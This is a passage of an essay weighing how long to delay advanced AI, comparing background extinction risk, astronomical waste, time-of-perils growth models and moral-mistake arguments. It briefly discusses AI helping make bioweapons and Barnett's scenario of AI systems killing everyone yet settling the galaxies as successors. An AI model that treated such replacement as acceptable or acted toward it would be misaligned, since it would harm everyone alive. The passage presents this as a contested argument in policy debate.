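AI that falls short of superintelligence may also change the background risk. Bostrom expects that if such systems sharply change the death rate, they are more likely to raise it. They could help people make new biological weapons, put large numbers of autonomous drones in the sky, undermine politics, or raise the stakes between rival powers enough to start a major war. A pause at that point would prolong the world's exposure to these dangers and delay the more advanced AI that might contain them.

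Biology is the clearest case. Very few people want to start a catastrophic pandemic, but Ord notes that language models increase the number who could, which makes it more likely that someone is both willing and able. According to Longterm Wiki, experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought that AI capabilities would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent. An epidemic is far less severe than extinction, and the survey did not measure h directly. But in the worked example, a similar fivefold rise in background risk, from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, would cut the best wait from 79 years to zero, as would any rise to above 0.25 per cent.

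Technology can also lower background risk. Before Covid, developing a vaccine had taken at least about ten years, but in 2020 several were ready within one. Ord is also enthusiastic about metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and so can detect unknown pathogens, and about cleaning indoor air with filters and ultraviolet light. These methods work against both natural and engineered diseases and do little to help an attacker. If such defences halved background risk to 0.05 per cent, the best wait would grow to about 144 years.

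The danger during a halt therefore depends on when it starts as well as how long it lasts. A ban imposed before AI could help with biological weapons would avoid much of the extra danger. A later ban would have to control existing systems, or the higher risk would last for the entire wait.

### Reducing the other risks first

People who favour waiting can reply that we should reduce background risk directly, through measures such as better air filters and arms treaties, which don't depend on a finished theory of ethics. Ord would secure humanity against the most urgent dangers before beginning a long reflection, although Dai doubts that humanity could be secure while its own flaws remained. In the worked example, cutting background risk from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent raises the overall chance of success from 84 to 96 per cent, because a much longer and more productive wait is then worth the risk.

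It is uncertain how much defences can reduce the non-AI risks. More than a third of Ord's total for these comes from unforeseen risks, which are hard to build specific defences against. The response to Covid is also discouraging. Ord had expected at least a brief surge of spending on defences against future pandemics, but he found the British response disappointing and the American one worse.

Advocates of caution also warn that using AI to reduce a small risk could create a larger one. In *What is the risk level below which you'd be OK with unpausing AI?*, a supporter of a pause accepts that AI might help with climate change and eventually with nuclear war, but points out that this might take several more generations of models, each with its own chance of disaster. If each generation carried a 1-in-10,000 risk, ten of them would add up to the risk Ord assigns to nuclear war over a whole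 century.

This reply is very strong against nuclear war alone, since Ord puts the risk from AI a hundred times higher. It is weaker against all the other dangers together, which come to about 9 per cent a century on his figures, compared with 10 per cent for AI. But the decision to wait can be made a year at a time, rather than for a whole century. With a launch risk of 10 per cent and a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, one more year of waiting is worth it if safety work lowers the launch risk to about 9.91 per cent or less. That is a modest target for engineering, but it may not be for philosophy, where expert opinion has hardly moved in a decade.

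*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers building superintelligence early so that it can guide humanity through other dangerous inventions, such as advanced synthetic biology. But hurrying leaves less time to solve alignment, which could cancel the benefit or even raise the total risk. The paper also describes an alternative, Bostrom's idea of differential technological development, in which people slow down the most dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones. This could considerably weaken the case against waiting, because many of the worst non-AI dangers would come from inventions that do not exist yet. If people delay those inventions too, the risk from them does not build up each year.

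### Could faster progress be safer?

*Existential Risk and Growth*, by the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), develops the opposite argument, which Aschenbrenner first put forward in 2020. On this view, humanity may be in a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet able or willing to protect itself. If so, faster progress gets people through the dangerous period sooner. A hundred years at a risk of 0.1 per cent a year gives about a 9.5 per cent chance of catastrophe. Passing through the same stages in fifty years, at the same yearly risk, gives about 4.9 per cent. If technology stopped instead, the yearly risk would stay where it was and catastrophe would become inevitable. Even returning to the world of 1924 would not help in the long run, because humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

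One explanation for why the danger should eventually pass is that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they become willing to give up more income for protection. On this account, the yearly risk first rises with technology and then falls. In one illustrative simulation, with the present risk set at 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving in the long run. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that by roughly 0.7 percentage points, even though it makes the next few decades more dangerous.

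Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that other writers have mostly asserted the time of perils without a strong defence. Their own defence depends on people's appetite for extra consumption fading quickly enough as they get richer, and on governments responding sensibly. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a world run by transformative AI in which nobody reduces the danger and faster growth increases the yearly risk of extinction. When the appetite for consumption fades quickly, planners in that model tolerate very little extinction risk, however much faster AI would make the economy grow. So the same condition that makes people willing to give up consumption for safety in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model also makes a risky launch unattractive in this one.

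For biology, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) puts the chance that faster science is harmful at about 6 per cent. It multiplies a 25 per cent chance that the experts who foresee great danger are right, a 50 per cent chance that science can still affect when the danger begins, and a 50 per cent chance that faster science does not bring humanity to safety sooner. These are rough guesses, but they suggest that someone worried about pandemics need not oppose scientific progress in general.

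The argument for speed is much less clear for superintelligence. Faster progress reduces the time people spend in a dangerous state, but the danger of superintelligence comes mainly from the step of creating it. If each new technology carries a fixed risk however quickly people develop it, acceleration brings the risk forward without changing its size, and stopping before the most dangerous step avoids that step's risk altogether. If haste makes the step riskier, acceleration does harm. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the effect of acceleration ambiguous in such cases and say their results are no argument against regulating dangerous technologies.

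One of their examples is close to Dai's worry. In it, the yearly risk depends on technology, which people can accelerate, and on protective policies and tools, which improve at their own pace. If technology grows slowly enough, the protections outpace it and humanity has a chance of surviving forever. If people accelerate technology alone, the chance of long-run survival can drop to zero. Philosophical understanding would be one of the protections left behind if AI sped up everything except philosophy.

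## How much does the long-run future lose with each year of delay?

A civilisation that starts to spread through space later will have fewer resources, because stars burn their fuel in the meantime and distant galaxies move out of reach. On the impersonal view, the loss from waiting includes the people who could have lived on those resources. Binder's stopping rule leaves out this loss because it treats a good future as equally valuable whenever it begins.

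### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom gave this loss its name in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. He considers only the roughly 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes our own. He estimates that with very advanced technology, the energy of one star could power 10⁴² computing operations a second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so each star could support about 10²⁵ simulated minds, and the supercluster about 10³⁸. If each mind lives for a century, about 10²⁹ potential lives are lost for every second of delay in settling the supercluster.

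Bostrom repeats the calculation for people with ordinary bodies. If ten billion of them could live around each star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and the loss would be about 10¹⁴ potential lives a second. He rounds the loss up in both calculations, and exact division gives about a third as much. Even that lower figure is hundreds of times the number of people who have ever lived.

Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, even though these numbers seem to favour speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a year's delay wastes only about a billionth of what is available, while extinction loses all of it. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, so he concludes that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Population size doesn't affect this comparison, because it multiplies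 both losses equally.

Critics who cite astronomical waste against caution face a difficulty. If they count the year that trillions of unborn people would lose to delay, they must also count the possibility that a failed launch of advanced AI would prevent any of those people from ever living.

### Why the yearly share is so small

*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) calculates how quickly galaxies move out of reach. Because space is expanding at an accelerating rate, no signal or spacecraft that leaves Earth today can ever reach galaxies more than 16.5 billion light years away. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, less than 5 per cent of those we can observe. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that our radio signals will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, some 200 million times as many as in Bostrom's supercluster.

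Each year the limit of the reachable universe moves inward by about one light year, and about three galaxies become permanently unreachable. The limit is about 16.5 billion light years away, and volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is about three parts in 16.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one part in five billion. A delay of a million years would lose 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies, 50 million years would lose 1 per cent, and a billion years about 20 per cent. The proportions are much the same for any spacecraft that travels faster than 2 per cent of the speed of light.

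On this measure, a one per cent better chance of success is worth a delay of about 50 million years, five times Bostrom's minimum. Ord had already rejected a "grand strategy of haste" in *The Precipice* for this reason. In his 2026 exchange with Dai, he said the long reflection should ideally take thousands of years, with an upper bound of millions of years before humanity starts to lose appreciable fractions of the future.

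Stars would also burn fuel during the delay, but Ord suspects that this matters little. Stars radiate less than 0.1 per cent of their mass as light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent, so a civilisation that could tap that energy would lose little to starlight. It might even save its fuel on purpose, because erasing information takes less energy at lower temperatures. The same fuel could support vastly more computation once the universe has cooled for hundreds of billions of years. Other researchers question the value of that strategy, and the civilisation would still have to reach the galaxies in time.

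All these figures are based on the standard model of cosmology, in which dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density. If the expansion stopped accelerating, people could eventually reach an unlimited number of galaxies, and each year of delay would lose less. If dark energy grew denser, the expansion could eventually tear apart even atoms, leaving much less time. Measurements fit the standard model but do not yet rule out the alternatives.

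### If lost galaxies were the only cost

The stopping rule gives the length of delay these figures would justify. In the earlier example, the launch risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 1 per cent of its value each year. If each year of delay lost one billionth of the long-run future's value and did no other harm, the best wait would be about 1,450 years. With Ord's fraction of one in five billion, it would be about 1,610 years, by which time the launch risk would be 1 in 50 million.

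The slower the progress, the longer it is best to wait, by a wide margin. The table compares a world in which waiting loses only galaxies with two in which humanity could also die out during the wait. One of these has a natural extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year, and the other has a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, close to Ord's estimates.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Lost galaxies only | With natural risk | With 0.1% background risk |
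|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,610 years | 746 years | 79 years |
| 0.1% | 13,800 years | 5,160 years | none |
| 0.01% | 115,000 years | 28,700 years | none |
| 0.001% | 921,000 years | 66,300 years | none |
| 0.0001% | 6.9 million years | none | none |

If nothing else could destroy a civilisation, its best choice would be to wait almost seven million years, even if safety improved by only a millionth of its value each year. Critics fear this kind of result. But our civilisation does face other risks, and even the natural risk of extinction each year is more than 5,000 times the share of galaxies lost to a year's delay. In the 79-year example, adding the lost galaxies to a calculation that already includes background risk brings the launch forward by about ten minutes.

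Astronomical waste is therefore a very weak reason to hurry, but the other dangers keep the best wait far short of millions of years.

The loss from a year's delay is so small that the rule is also hard to use. Ord points out that another year would be worth it if it raised humanity's chance of success, or the quality of what it went on to achieve, by one part in five billion. Nobody could show that another year of philosophy would fail to do that, or rule out an equally small harm, such as a slightly higher chance that a reckless government takes the lead. A government that decided by such margins would be guessing about effects far too small to test. With a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the required improvement is about one part in a thousand. That is still hard to measure, but people can at least argue about it with evidence.

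### Whose loss counts, and when

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom recognises that speed matters much more on a person-affecting view, since a century's delay would deprive nearly everyone now alive of the chance of a far longer and better life. In his 2026 models, which are based on that view, the best delay is usually years or decades.

Discounting the future also shortens the best wait. Suppose welfare counts for 0.1 per cent less with each year before it occurs. If almost all of the future's value comes after the launch, this discount has the same effect on the stopping rule as a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, and the best wait drops from 1,610 years to 79. With a discount of 1 per cent a year, it drops to zero. Waiting thousands of years makes sense only for someone who counts possible people fully and gives their welfare the same weight whenever they live.

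The argument also works only if delay lowers existential risk, since the same numbers would be an equally strong reason against a delay that raised it.

### Would AI settle the galaxies anyway?

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, denies that the argument applies to AI. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave no intelligent life to settle space, but AI systems that did so would still exist, and they might build a civilisation and spread across the galaxies. Barnett calls this a catastrophe of replacement. It would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive today, but he doesn't think it would destroy the long-run future.

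He therefore weighs the deaths that AI might cause against the deaths it might prevent. He would accept a one-year delay to lower the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay to lower it by one. A simple count of deaths supports both judgements. With eight billion people alive, lowering the risk by ten percentage points avoids 800 million expected deaths, while about 62 million people die from all causes in a year. Lowering it by one point avoids 80 million expected deaths, while about 620 million people die in a decade.

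Barnett's comparison depends on how good the AI civilisation would be. If it would be worth 99 per cent as much as ours, the best wait falls from 1,610 years to about 1,150, when lost galaxies are the only cost. With a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the effect is much greater, because successors worth more than about 55 per cent as much as us would cut the best wait from 79 years to zero. (Both calculations leave out the deaths of people alive today, and assume that no other catastrophe would leave successors.)

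But before the launch, advocates of caution want to know, among other things, whether such successors would be conscious and whether their lives would be good. Barnett thinks that people who doubt machine consciousness wrongly treat biological material as special. Even if he is right, a conscious civilisation could be miserable. One commenter replied that his values would not disappear when he died, and that he would prefer that the 10²³ future lives not involve horrific torture.

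Barnett also argues that the effects of a delay would fade over such long periods. Experts cannot agree on what a housing policy will do in thirty years, so he doubts that anyone can predict what an AI policy will do in a billion. This is a good objection to detailed forecasts, but it is weaker against predictions of permanent outcomes, such as lock-in or extinction with no successors. Advocates of a delay would still have to show that delay makes lock-in less likely or improves the values that get locked in.

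His third reason is that technologies such as aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safe mainly because people used them, found the faults and fixed them. He thinks AI is improving in the same way, so a halt would mostly interrupt that process. This may well be true of many engineering faults, but it is a poor guide to mistakes that nobody survives and to philosophical mistakes that never show up in use.

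### The cost of one moral mistake

So far we have assumed that a launch either succeeds completely or fails completely. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, argues that most of the possible value could be lost even if nobody dies. They use "eutopia" for a future close to the best one achievable, and compare reaching it to finding a small, distant island. They argue that only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of the possible value, unless people make serious, coordinated efforts to promote the best futures.

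Suppose the value of the future is the product of several factors, each between zero and one. These might include how people treat digital minds, how many people they create and what kinds of experience they promote. A civilisation that gets nine out of ten factors exactly right but scores 0.1 on the last achieves only a tenth of what it could have. Several smaller mistakes can lose almost as much, since ten scores of 0.8 multiply to about 0.11. This model leaves out futures worse than nothing, and including them would make moral mistakes even more damaging. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse says they set such futures aside to keep the argument focused, not because these futures are unimportant or very unlikely.

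In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a sequel by the same two writers, MacAskill says he once thought that the future, if humanity survived, would on average be worth less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He now estimates 5 to 10 per cent.

Estimates that low could make waiting for philosophy much more valuable. Suppose the expected future is worth 7.5 per cent of the best one, and a period of reflection would raise this to 8.5 per cent, multiplying the future's value by about 1.13. If the only harm from delay were lost galaxies, this gain would justify waiting about 600 million years. With a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, it would justify only about 125 years. Doubling the value to 15 per cent would justify nearly 700 years, about three times the 223-year limit for removing a 20 per cent risk of extinction. These calculations assume that the reflection works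 and that people act on what they learn.

The case for waiting also depends on how much it matters to reach the best future. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse warns that measuring everything against the best possible future can make very good ones seem barren. A future worth only one hundred-thousandth of the maximum might still be far better than the world today. Someone who would be content with a peaceful, prosperous world, and sees little extra value in filling the galaxies with the best possible lives, has much less reason to wait for the perfect moral theory.

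### Could agreement or trade recover the loss?

If people would come to agree on the right values after the launch, they wouldn't need to settle ethics beforehand, only to survive and keep their options open. In the sequel, Forethought finds such agreement unlikely, even with superintelligent advisers.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people today agree that health and wealth are good partly because both are useful for almost any goal. This agreement may break down once technology lets people pursue their ultimate goals directly. For example, a life designed for the greatest pleasure might look nothing like one designed to satisfy as many preferences as possible. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so views that are close together now may end up very far apart after much more of it.

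They add an argument that holds whether or not there are objective moral facts. If there are, the truth may be so strange that people who learn it don't want to act on it. If there aren't, people who start with different values have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who want to maximise happiness might disagree about which experiences are happiest and what kinds of minds should have them.

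The second possibility also affects the value of waiting. If there are no objective answers, a longer delay may help people understand their own values without bringing them closer to agreement.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about trade. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar society and a minority wants as much happiness as possible throughout the universe. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Similarly, if most people did not care about digital minds but could treat them well with little sacrifice, those who did care could pay them to do it. Groups with different goals could sometimes share resources too, for instance by creating beings who are both very happy and very wise.

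Under good conditions, trade of this kind could secure a large share of the value without anyone settling which moral theory is correct. But it works badly if several groups want as many galaxies as possible for incompatible purposes, because each group would lose a lot by its own standards if it gave up resources. It also fails if a few people hold all the power and none of them has the right values, or if a majority bans what a minority cares about most.

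Threats are another danger. For example, someone could threaten to torture animals unless people who care about them give him what he wants. If bad outcomes count for more than good ones, carrying out even a small proportion of such threats could destroy most of the value of the future. Forethought thinks the most likely route to a mostly great future is partial agreement followed by trade, but it does not conclude that such a future is likely.

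If trade can largely secure a good future, the preparation before a launch is mainly political. People would need to keep power widely spread, make agreements enforceable and prevent extortion. That delay could end while philosophers still disagreed, although the people designing the institutions would need some idea of which beings' interests to protect. If trade would fail, the future depends more on the values of whoever is in charge, so better moral understanding is worth a longer wait if those people would act on it.

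People also disagree about when such a delay should happen. One participant in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* wanted to pause immediately, so that people could work on metaphilosophy and on AI's philosophical competence before the first human-level systems arrived. Another guessed that a pause might do ten times as much good once AI could help with the work, and preferred an international pause in two years to one now. Only about six galaxies, out of the 20 billion we can reach, will become unreachable in those two years, so the choice depends on how much AI could help with philosophy by then and whether governments could still pause AI development.
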